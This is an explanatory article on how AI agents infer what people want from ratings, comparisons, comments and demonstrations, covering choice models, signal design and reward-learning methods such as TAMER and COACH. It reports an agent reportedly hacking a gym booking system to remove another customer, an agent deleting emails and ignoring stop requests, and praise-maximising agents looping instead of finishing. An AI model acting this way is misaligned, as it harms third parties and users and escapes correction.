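# The listening problem: how AI agents learn from ratings, rankings, comments and other human feedback

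## How people teach agents and what the agent has to infer

The listening problem is how to work out what a person wants from the limited signals they give an AI system, and then change the system's behaviour to match. These signals include star ratings, choices between two outputs, demonstrations and complaints. Anyone who builds a chatbot or a household robot faces this problem, because nobody can write down in advance everything a user will care about.

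*An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) covers an AI agent that reportedly broke into a gym's software and removed another person from a waiting list. (OpenClaw is a program that lets a language model run commands and use a person's accounts.) TechRadar's *I thought asking an AI agent to book a gym class* gives the wording of such a request: "move me to the top of the list". A human assistant would probably take that to mean phoning the gym and asking, or watching for a cancellation. Read literally, the request allows any method that works. To interpret it as a human assistant would, an agent has to infer things the user never mentioned, such as that other people's places matter and that a gym class doesn't justify breaking into software.

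Suppose the user then complains, "Don't do that again." The agent has to infer what "that" covers, which might be the hacking, the removal of another customer, or acting without asking. It also has to change its behaviour in a way that lasts beyond next month and applies to a restaurant's booking system as well as a gym's, without becoming too timid to join a waiting list. The listening problem includes both inference and lasting change, and a system can succeed at either one while failing at the other.

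### The basic vocabulary

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from all the agent's past actions and observations to probabilities for its next action. In a language model the policy is the neural network, and an action is the next word or piece of a word. A trajectory is one complete piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movement across a room or a written answer.

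A reward function gives each trajectory a number for how good it is. In many technical settings it scores every step and adds up the scores, but for a written answer one score for the whole is enough. The teacher, the person whose feedback the agent learns from, has a reward function only in the sense that they like some outputs more than others, and nobody sees it directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats the person as a source that can answer questions about the reward but can't provide the function itself. Developers instead use a learned estimate of the function, called a reward model.

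In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score called a reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought more reward. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already has a general skill, such as writing. The network can learn by copying good examples or by reinforcement learning.

Kaufmann and colleagues describe how these parts form a loop. The system shows the teacher some trajectories, records the teacher's answers, fits a reward model to those answers, trains the policy to score well on that model, and repeats. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the feedback. Leike and colleagues describe the split between reward model and policy as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it. The teacher then doesn't have to judge every action or know which of a thousand steps led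 to a good result. Leike and colleagues say this approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. They admit exceptions, such as questions with only a yes-or-no answer, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it.

Suppose an assistant has written three summaries of the same document, each with a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and another for brevity. The teacher gives accuracy a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1.

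| Summary | Accuracy | Brevity | Value to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Summary A is completely accurate but far too long. B is short but gets some things wrong, and C is weak on both accuracy and length. The assistant can measure these two features but doesn't know their weights, so it has to estimate the last column.

### The signals people give

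Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, survey the ways in which people reveal what they want, some deliberate and some not. The main kinds are these:

- A rating judges one output on its own, such as four stars for summary A.
- A comparison picks the better of two outputs, and a ranking orders three or more.
- A demonstration shows the task done, here by the teacher writing a summary.
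- A correction changes what the agent did, by cutting a paragraph or pushing a robot's arm aside.
- A comment is free language about the output, such as "too long", which Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, use as evidence of the teacher's reward function.
- An interruption, such as pressing the off switch, implies that whatever came next would have been worse than stopping.
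- Unsolicited feedback is evidence in users' ordinary replies and behaviour. It is noisy: in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), training on it raised scores on one benchmark and not on a harder one.
- The state of a room can count too, since shoes lined up by the door suggest that somebody wants them there.

These signals carry very different amounts of information. Nguyen (2023), in *Why is human-AI communication an important research topic?*, argues that the traditional training methods limit what people can tell an agent. In reinforcement learning, people give it a number. In imitation learning, where the agent copies a person, they label the correct low-level action. Developers can collect or simulate both kinds of feedback in bulk, which has made them good for teaching general skills. But a user with a personal preference has to express an abstract idea as a number, so what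 reaches the agent may be incomplete or ambiguous. If the teacher gives summary A four stars out of five, the teacher may have disliked its length or tone, or may never give five stars. The comment "too long" would tell the agent which explanation is right.

One drawback of language, which Nguyen also points out, is that it is unclear what single objective the agent should optimise during training. The objective is obvious when feedback comes as numbers (get more reward) and nearly as obvious when it comes as action labels (match them).

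People who can give feedback in words, not just ratings, don't always make much use of the option. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 38,992 contained feedback, often as vague as "The flow is not natural". They then interviewed 16 people, most of them at technology companies or universities. Several defaulted to instructions like "Improve the flow", and one explained, "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives." The group was small and unrepresentative, but the interviews suggest that replacing star ratings with a text box won't by itself remove the ambiguity.

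### From a choice to a guess about the teacher

To get from a signal to an estimate of the reward function, the agent needs a choice model, an assumption about how the teacher's wants produce the feedback they give. The standard one is noisily rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It says that people tend to pick the better option but sometimes don't, and that the odds of picking an option rise exponentially with its reward. For two options:

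P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the teacher's rewards for the two options. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the teacher picks the better one. With β = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe as the most common basis for learning from comparisons.

In the summary example, A beats B by 0.5 and C by 2.5, so with β = 1 the teacher picks A over B 62% of the time and A over C 92% of the time. The teacher makes more mistakes on close calls than on easy ones, which seems about right for people. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random. At β = 5 they pick A over B 92% of the time. As β grows without limit, they never err, and choosing A over B becomes a hard constraint that r(A) must be at least r(B).

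The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward gap, so a careful teacher with mild preferences can produce the same clicks as a careless teacher with strong preferences. The agent cannot tell them apart from any number of comparisons unless it knows something else about the scale.

The agent uses the formula in reverse, to infer the teacher's weights from a choice. Suppose the assistant is deciding between the real teacher and an imaginary one with the weights swapped, who would value A at 1 and B at 3.5. It starts at even odds, and then the teacher picks A over B. The real teacher would do that with probability 0.62 and the imaginary one with probability 0.08, so Bayes' rule gives the assistant 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.08), or about 89% confidence that the teacher cares more about accuracy. Had it assumed β = 5, the same click would have made it more than 99.99% confident. If such a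 click were a slip, the assistant would be nearly certain of the wrong weights. Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward.

Clicks are the easy case because the options are already trajectories, whereas a press of the off switch or a sentence is not. Jeon and colleagues handle these signals with a grounding, which maps a signal to the behaviour it refers to. They ground pressing the off switch as "what the robot had done so far, then standing still", and leaving it alone as the robot's original plan. Pressing the switch then becomes a choice between two trajectories, and the formula applies as before. The grounding of a sentence is the set of trajectories that fit its words. The gym request goes wrong at this step because the set of all trajectories that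 end with the user's name on top includes the break-in.

### The bootstrapping problem

Designers can write a grounding for an off switch by hand, but not for everything a person might say, and even simple signals vary in meaning from one person to the next. Leike and colleagues note that people who train agents with numerical rewards often give numbers that depend on how the agent is currently behaving, so an agent that treats them as fixed scores will misinterpret them. Ideally the agent would learn how its teachers give feedback, but to learn this from feedback, it must already be able to interpret some of it. Leike and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem.

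To get around this, they propose starting with well-established signals, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using what the agent learns from these to teach it the next kind. For instance, comparisons between summaries of different lengths could show the assistant roughly what this teacher means by "too long", and it could then learn from that comment alone. They also propose training agents on easier tasks and having them help the teacher judge harder ones. They leave open whether the early agents' mistakes would grow in the process.

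Present-day language models have a head start because they learn a great deal of ordinary language before anyone corrects them. They still often struggle to act on corrections within a conversation, according to Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*. This Google DeepMind group trained the skill directly. A student model works on a maths problem while a second model, which has the correct answer, comments on its attempts. The whole conversation earns a reward only if the student reaches a valid solution. No one has to label what each comment meant, because using the comments well helps the student reach the answer. Models that practised on maths also became better at using feedback on code, and vice versa.

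This avoids the circularity, but it requires problems with checkable answers. When a teacher finds summary A too long, there is no answer key to confirm it, and success on maths and code can't show how well the skill would carry over to matters of taste.

### Making the change last and carry over

An agent can understand an instruction and still lose it when its earlier conversation is condensed. Willison (2026) reproduces an account by Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent condenses its earlier conversation to save space, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. The agent then deleted one email after another. Yue's messages telling it to stop had no effect, as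 the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also reports.

Fine-tuning lasts longer because it alters the network, but the model may then apply the lesson where it doesn't belong. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied comments like "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". With the methods of the time, the better a model obeyed such a comment where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed where it didn't. Putting the comment in the prompt caused overgeneralisation too. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) describes a method that breaks a comment into parts and sorts them before the model is updated. One part may call for a change to the model's default behaviour, another for a change only under certain conditions, and another, such as an unrelated request, for no change.

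*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) measured how much a correction helps on the next task. An agent failed a task, then used feedback to repair its work until the result passed. The researchers then gave an agent a related task with no record of that episode, a record of the failure alone, or the full record including the repair. On one set of 100 insurance and consulting tasks, the agent succeeded 42 times with no record, 23 times with the failure alone, and 67 times with the full record. The difference between 23 and 67 overstates the gain from correction, because of the 46 tasks the agent passed with the full record but not with the failure alone, 22 were ones it could already do with no record. On a second set, drawn from banking, law and consulting, the agent succeeded 44, 42 and 41 times respectively, so correction didn't help overall.

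Zhang and Lin's reading of the agents' actions suggests a likely reason. Many corrections in the first set taught a procedure, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards, and breaches of that rule fell from 55 to two. In the second set, a correction could commit the agent to a choice that suited only the original task. One new request asked for mid-year discounting, a convention for valuing future cash, but the agent's notes described full-year discounting as approved by the user. The agent worked out both versions and submitted the full-year one. These hand-picked cases show that an old approval can override a new instruction, but not how often this happens.

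*COUNTERMEM* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a system that stores corrections for later use. The system's success rate fell from 67.4% in the original environment to 52.6% in a new one. On look-alike tasks, where a familiar correction no longer fits, it succeeded 49.8% of the time, compared with 36.4% for an earlier system, ReasoningBank. Both systems retrieved stored guidance in about nine out of ten cases, so determining whether a correction applied was harder than finding one.

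## Choosing which kind of feedback to ask for

Before an agent can learn from a teacher, its designer has to decide what kind of feedback to ask for. The summary assistant could show five stars under each summary, put two summaries side by side, or offer a text box. These options differ in how much they can express, how much of the teacher's time they take, how reliable the answers are and how easily an algorithm can use them.

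### The main design choices

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted the feedback in them along nine dimensions. Four of these matter most to someone choosing a signal:

- **Absolute or relative.** A comparison supplies its own reference point, and a rating doesn't. A teacher who has just read three terrible summaries may give summary B five stars, but would probably still place it below summary A.
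- **Number of possible answers.** A thumbs-up button allows two answers and a slider allows hundreds. More options can carry more information, but they also make it less likely that the teacher would give the same answer twice.
- **Instance or feature.** "I prefer A to B" concerns two summaries. "Too long" concerns a feature, so it may apply to every summary the assistant ever writes.
- **Requested or volunteered.** A thumbs-down that somebody bothered to click probably reflects a strong opinion. The same click in answer to a question may reflect a mild one.

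The other five dimensions are the purpose of the feedback, whether the person gives it explicitly, whether it concerns behaviour they saw, how long a stretch of behaviour it covers, and whether the agent has other sources to learn from.

Metz and colleagues also propose seven qualities of good feedback. Expressiveness is whether people can convey what they mean, and ease is how little effort that takes. Precision is whether they would give the same answer again, and unbiasedness is whether their errors cancel out. Informativeness is how much the feedback improves the reward model. Definiteness is whether the system has information about how uncertain the feedback is, and context independence is whether the feedback means the same thing in other circumstances. Improving one quality can worsen another. For example, a larger set of answers can make feedback more informative but less precise.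 Metz and colleagues mostly rely on earlier literature to support such effects, so a designer still needs measurements.

### How much information a signal can carry

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A signal with N equally likely answers carries log₂ N bits, so the agent can learn at most that much from it.

| Signal | Possible answers | Upper limit | Limit per output read |
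|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two outputs | 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Five-star rating | 5 | 2.3 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Full ranking of four outputs | 24 | 4.6 bits | 1.1 bits |

A ranking of four items has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. It gives the results of six pairwise comparisons but carries less than six bits of information, because some results follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

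Ratings carry less information than they seem to, because people don't use all the points on a scale equally. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), about 80% of answers scored above 4 on a seven-point scale. If all seven scores were equally common, each rating would carry about 2.8 bits of information. With 80% of scores above 4, the most it can carry on average is about 2.4 bits.

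Mistakes lower the figures further. If the teacher picks the worse of two outputs with probability e, and the assistant starts with even odds on which is better, a comparison carries

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits.

In the summary example with β = 1, the teacher picks A over B only 62% of the time. That click carries about 0.04 bits, so the assistant would need more than 20 such clicks to match one error-free click. Errors also reduce the information in ratings. Suppose the teacher gives the star rating they mean 60% of the time and otherwise slips one star up or down (or 80% of the time at the ends of the scale, where they can slip only one way). The limit on what one rating can convey then falls from 2.3 bits to about 1.2.

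A comment has no such simple limit because nobody can list the possible comments. Twenty words can form an enormous number of sentences, but most differences between them are in wording and reveal nothing about the teacher's reward function. A comment's usefulness depends on how many candidate reward functions it rules out, and that depends on whether the agent can ground it. If the teacher says summary A is "too long", the assistant learns that the teacher cares about brevity. A comparison with B would not reveal this, since the teacher prefers A despite its length. The assistant might learn almost nothing from a vaguer comment.

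A demonstration shows only that one trajectory is at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting point, whereas comparisons can rank any two trajectories. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a full set of comparisons therefore narrows down the reward function more than demonstrations or corrections can. But this result assumes unlimited, error-free comparisons. A teacher with five minutes may do better to write one ideal summary, which implies a preference for it over every other summary of that document, than to compare a few pairs.

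### Scores are noisier than comparisons

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that people may not make the same kind of random error when they rate items as when they compare them. Ratings may therefore be worse than comparisons, even though anyone can turn ratings into comparisons by sorting them.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that assumption in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Some workers answered each question with a number, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors.

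| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

Comparing items produced fewer errors and took less time than scoring them in all seven experiments, including the three not in this table. For city distances, an error rate of 17% leaves 0.34 bits of information per comparison, while 46% leaves about 0.005. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each one. Converting scores into comparisons is somewhat unfair to scores, though, because it discards the size of the gap between them. Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial of both formats on items with known answers,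 and choosing comparisons if their error rate is low enough. That works for city distances, but a designer can't look up how good a summary is.

Noisy ratings can still be good enough to train an agent. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people often gave different ratings to behaviour of similar quality, but agents that learned from those ratings did only slightly worse than agents that learned from simulated ones.

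### How often ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and comparisons of the same outputs agree. They used 500 pairs of answers from the language model Alpaca-7B. Thirteen workers rated answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and 13 others picked the better answer in a pair or called the two equal. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers pooled three of their judgements.

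The two formats led to the same verdict on only 40.6% of pairs. Unrelated verdicts with the same mix of wins and ties would have matched about 33% of the time. Most of the mismatches were mild, with one format producing a winner and the other a tie in 45% of all pairs. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs.

Different people supplied the ratings and the comparisons, and much of the inconsistency between the two looks like ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues checked one worker's comparisons against the pooled comparisons of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a point whenever only one side called a tie. By the same rule, the pooled ratings and pooled comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. The format probably did make some difference, because two pooled verdicts should agree more often than a pooled verdict and a single worker's.

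The workers' explanations suggest how the feedback format could affect their judgments. In one case, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, but workers who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions.

The feedback format also changed which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. The comparison-trained model's picks beat a reference system 45.1% of the time when people judged by comparison, against 39.2% for the ratings-trained model's picks. That advantage disappeared when people judged by rating.

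Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement with a different design. Their annotators saw both answers together, rated each out of five, and then stated which was better and by how much. The gap in helpfulness ratings correlated with the stated preference at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. This design partly builds in the agreement, because someone who has just given one answer four stars and another two is unlikely to then prefer the second. Even so, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, which means the comparison picked up differences too fine for a five-point scale. A designer who wants both ratings and preferences should therefore collect them from the same person, with both outputs in view.

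### What each signal costs

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, timed annotators working on short summaries of Reddit posts. Choosing between two summaries took 61.5 seconds, writing a comment on a summary's most important flaw took 182.5, and writing an ideal summary took 195.5. A comment therefore has to be about three times as useful as a comparison to justify the time, and here it was only 13 seconds faster than writing the ideal summary. But these summaries were at most 48 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). For a ten-page report, a comment might still take three minutes while a rewrite takes a day. The comparisons were quick but not very reliable, with two annotators agreeing 70% of the time on a selected sample.

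With long outputs, reading takes most of the time, so asking for more detailed feedback adds little. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to compare two long answers, mark the passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for the comparison alone. A language model then rewrote the disliked passages, and the researchers trained it to prefer the rewrites. Human judges rated the resulting model 169 Elo points above one trained on plain comparisons, equivalent to winning about 73% of head-to-head contests. However, the test used only 40 prompts and four judges, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points.

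Comparisons aren't always faster than ratings either. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparisons among eight people judging image captions, who needed about ten seconds per rating. Comparing means reading two captions, which offsets much of the time saved. By contrast, the paper reports that in an art-judging task a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison ten, so comparisons may save more time when the judgement is hard.

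Written feedback is also worth collecting only if the algorithm can use it. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings, comparisons and written justifications for the same answers, then tested how often each model identified the better of two responses. The best ratings model scored 93.0%, and the best model trained on comparisons alone scored 92.7%. A model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1%, which rose to 90.0% when the researchers trained it on the verdicts alone. The justifications made this model less accurate, whereas the marked passages in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment helped, so the training method matters as much as how much information the feedback contains.

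### Helping people give better feedback

Paid annotators answer the questions put to them, but ordinary users often give vague feedback or none. From the 16 interviews in *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues identified four barriers, each with a part played by the chatbot and a part played by the user:

- **Common ground:** the chatbot drifts away from the task, and the user starts a new chat instead of correcting it.
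- **Verifiability:** the chatbot makes things up, and the user finds it too much work to check whether it followed their feedback.
- **Communication:** the user can't put the problem into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness:** the chatbot does too much or too little, and the user responds with something like "try again".

Some of the less experienced participants didn't know that they could give feedback at all.

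Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with aids aimed at these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a turn, or reuse common instructions with one click. They could open a side conversation to get clarifying questions from the model, and get advice on a message before sending it. They could also ask how the model had interpreted their feedback and compare two versions side by side. The team did not train the language model further.

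Twenty people, recruited through technology companies and universities, each did one writing task with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT. The tasks, such as writing a fellowship application, drew on personal experience, so the model needed information that only the user had.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 66% | 91% |
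| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% (not a significant difference) |
| Characters per feedback message | 242 | 585 |

Participants did not rate their final text or their own productivity significantly higher with FeedbackGPT. Some described more mental effort, and nine of the 20 felt that the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them. One said that commenting was more mentally demanding but gave them more control. More specific feedback may be worth that effort to a designer who wants training data, but the user has to make the effort immediately and, in this study, did not clearly get a better document in return.

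### Matching the signal to the job

The choice depends largely on how long the outputs are, how much time the teacher has, and whether the agent can already produce something worth judging.

| Situation | Signal to ask for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short outputs that are hard to score | Comparison | Doesn't show whether both outputs are bad |
| Checking whether outputs are good enough | Rating | People use the scale differently |
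| Several short outputs for the same request | Ranking | The teacher has to keep them all in mind |
| Long outputs with good and bad parts | Marked passages with reasons | Needs a suitable interface and training method |
| A general preference, or an expert with little time | Comment | The agent may misinterpret it |
| An agent that can't yet do the task | Demonstration | Takes longer as the task grows |
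| Everyday use by the public | Optional thumbs, with a follow-up question | Most people won't respond |

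## Learning from ratings

To learn from ratings, an agent has to predict how the teacher would rate a new output and then act on that prediction. The prediction is ordinary statistics, but choosing how to act is harder because the right action depends on what the teacher meant by "good". Researchers have built agents around three different interpretations of the word.

### Predicting the rating

The simplest approach is regression. The reward model r̂ gives each output x a number, and training adjusts the model to shrink the squared error

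L = (r̂(x) − y)²

where y is the teacher's rating. Suppose the teacher gives summary A five stars, B four and C one, and the assistant models the rating as a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity. The best-fitting weights are 4.95 for accuracy and 1.62 for brevity, which is close to the teacher's real ratio of three to one. A new summary with accuracy 0.9 and brevity 0.8 gets a prediction of 5.75 stars. No such rating exists, but the assistant only needs to know that this summary beats A. It can write several candidates and show the one with the highest prediction, or use the predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning.

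Regression assumes that the step from one star to two is as big as the step from four to five. Ordinal classification assumes only that the ratings come in order. White and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, divide the range of predicted rewards into bands, one per rating, with edges B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on. The probability of rating i is

Q(i) = exp(−k(r̂ − Bᵢ)(r̂ − Bᵢ₊₁)) / (the same expression summed over all ratings)

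and the loss is −log Q(y). When r̂ lies inside a band, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so that band gets the highest probability. The constant k sets how sharply the probability falls outside it. With three equal bands between 0 and 1 and k = 30, a prediction of 0.5 gives the middle rating a probability of 93%, and a prediction of 0.6 gives it 79%.

Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that this loss ignores how far apart two ratings are. The criticism fits an ordinary classifier better than this one, since the ordered bands already make distant ratings less likely. Their remedy is to train on both losses at once:

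L = L_class / (2λ_c²) + log λ_c + L_reg / (2λ_r²) + log λ_r

The model learns both λs along with the reward. A smaller λ gives its loss more weight, and the logarithms keep the λs from growing so large that neither loss has much effect. Wu and colleagues tested the method on six simulated control tasks, with 2,000 ratings and ten runs for each setting. The method consistently beat the classification method and, with a suitable number of rating levels, even beat an agent trained on the simulator's true reward. But the ratings were synthetic, made by dividing that true reward into bands, so the result is weak evidence that the method captures how people rate.

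*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* gets rid of the bands. Each training step takes one trajectory from every rating level, ranks them by predicted reward, and penalises the squared gap between rank and rating. Suppose the teacher rated C "bad" (0), B "neutral" (1) and A "good" (2), but the model puts B above A. The ranks for C, B and A are then 0, 2 and 1, and the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. (The actual method uses a smooth approximation of the ranks, because training needs small changes in the model to produce small changes in the loss.)

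With simulated ratings, this method achieved higher final scores than all its rivals in four of six tasks. The rivals included three methods that learn from comparisons. The test with real people used 100 ratings per person:

| Task | Final score, ranking loss | Final score, band loss |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,410 | 724 |
| Robot arm reaching a target | −27.7 | −44.6 |

Higher is better in both rows. The gains are large, but seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or AI. All eight had written guidance on which behaviours were better, so their ratings were probably more consistent than those of ordinary users judging by taste.

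### When an agent adds up praise

An agent can treat "good" as a reward in reinforcement learning and try to collect as much of it as possible over time. Such agents usually have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the value of a reward is multiplied by γ for every step the agent has to wait for it. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one.

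Suppose the assistant is editing summary A, which is too long. The teacher gives +1 for cutting a padded paragraph, −0.5 for putting one back, and +2 for submitting the finished summary, which ends the task. Once the padding is gone, the assistant can submit. It can also restore a paragraph, cut it again, and repeat this forever. The loop is worth

(−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Value of submitting now | Value of looping forever |
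|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 24.6 |

At γ = 0.9 or above, an assistant that maximises praise never submits. A bigger prize for submitting would help in the rows where γ is below 1, but at γ = 1 the loop of cutting and restoring paragraphs has infinite value, so no prize is big enough. The teacher would instead have to punish each restored paragraph at least as much as they praise each cut.

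People's feedback doesn't usually work like the standard reward signal in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal questioned whether human praise and criticism fit that signal at all. Thomaz and Breazeal continued the work in *Teachable robots* (2008), where people trained a simulated robot to cook. They found that teachers also used rewards to encourage what the robot should do next, but an ordinary learner would credit those rewards to what it had just done. Sixteen of the 18 teachers gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of the session, when the robot generally performed worst. Over the whole study, 69.8% of rewards were positive.

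In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, which reports those figures, Knox and Stone (2014) modelled 19 people's feedback on a task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, then trained agents to maximise the predicted feedback. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst performance the test allowed, even though the agents received more positive predicted feedback than at γ = 0. In a separate maze task, 86.6% of teachers created at least one loop in which the total feedback was positive.

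A partial solution is to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. Knox and Stone sent the agent back to the start of the maze each time it reached the goal, so it could keep earning praise. It then generally learned well at every discount factor below 1. Similarly, the summary assistant would have less reason to stall if it received another document after submitting each summary.

### Praise as a message

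These teachers may have been teaching well, but for a different kind of learner. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that people use praise to show which actions are correct and expect the learner to understand this. They asked 39 people to respond to single steps by virtual dogs, which were supposed to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Thirty-six gave feedback that made it worthwhile for a dog to walk in some loop, even by their own judgement of which mixtures of treats and scolding a dog would like.

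Another 180 people taught dogs that learned as they went along. Some dogs treated feedback as evidence about which action the teacher wanted, and people taught them the whole route. Others maximised reward, and these mostly learned to stay on the path but not to go into the house, because their teachers kept rewarding the steps along the way. A simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house taught both types of dog, so both could learn the task. People didn't switch to that strategy, even when they could see the dog going back and forth.

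But people don't all mean the same thing by their feedback. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 participants marked steps as correct or incorrect, while 16 seemed to mark squares as allowed or forbidden. The second group would praise a dog for walking along the path in the wrong direction. An agent that assumes "good" always means "that was the right action" will misinterpret their feedback.

### TAMER: predict the praise and take the best action

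TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) avoids loops by not adding up praise. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) reason that a person watching an agent has already considered where an action leads. Their rating therefore reflects the action's long-term value, so the agent can use it without adding later ratings.

The agent uses regression to learn a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the teacher's feedback on action a in situation s, then picks the action with the highest prediction. In the editing example, TAMER would submit, because +2 for submitting is higher than −0.5 for restoring a paragraph. When the teacher gives no feedback, the agent learns nothing, since the teacher may have stopped paying attention. If actions come too fast for a person to judge individually, TAMER spreads the feedback from each button press over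 the actions taken in the previous fraction of a second.

Knox and Stone had nine people train agents to play the falling-block game Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Several agents that learned from the game score alone had learned nothing by then, but after thousands of games the best of them cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, far more than the human-trained agents did at their peak.

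The drawback is that the teacher has to do the planning. An agent that looks only at the next rating can't learn the goal and find its own route there, so if the usual route is blocked, it needs more teaching. TAMER also treats a given action in a given situation as deserving roughly the same feedback whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected that teachers instead raise their standards as the agent improves.

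### COACH: judge the action against what the agent usually does

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that suspicion. Participants trained a virtual dog that was "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route. On average, participants praised the first step of that route if it improved on the dog's earlier performance and criticized it otherwise. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average feedback on that step was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

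The mathematical name for this kind of judgement is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q − V, where Q is the value of taking that action and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of doing what the agent usually does. If the assistant almost always produces summary C, worth 0.5 to the teacher, then summary B, worth 2.5, has an advantage of +2. Once the assistant almost always produces summary A, worth 3, B has an advantage of −0.5. A teacher may therefore praise B in March and criticise it in May without any change in preferences.

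COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the teacher's feedback f directly as an estimate of the advantage. In the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), f is −1, 0 or 1, and the policy's parameters θ change by

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action the agent took, ∇ log π is the direction that makes it more likely, and α is the step size. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If a lenient teacher adds the same amount to every rating in a given situation, the added amount has no effect on COACH's updates on average, because the pushes towards different actions cancel out.

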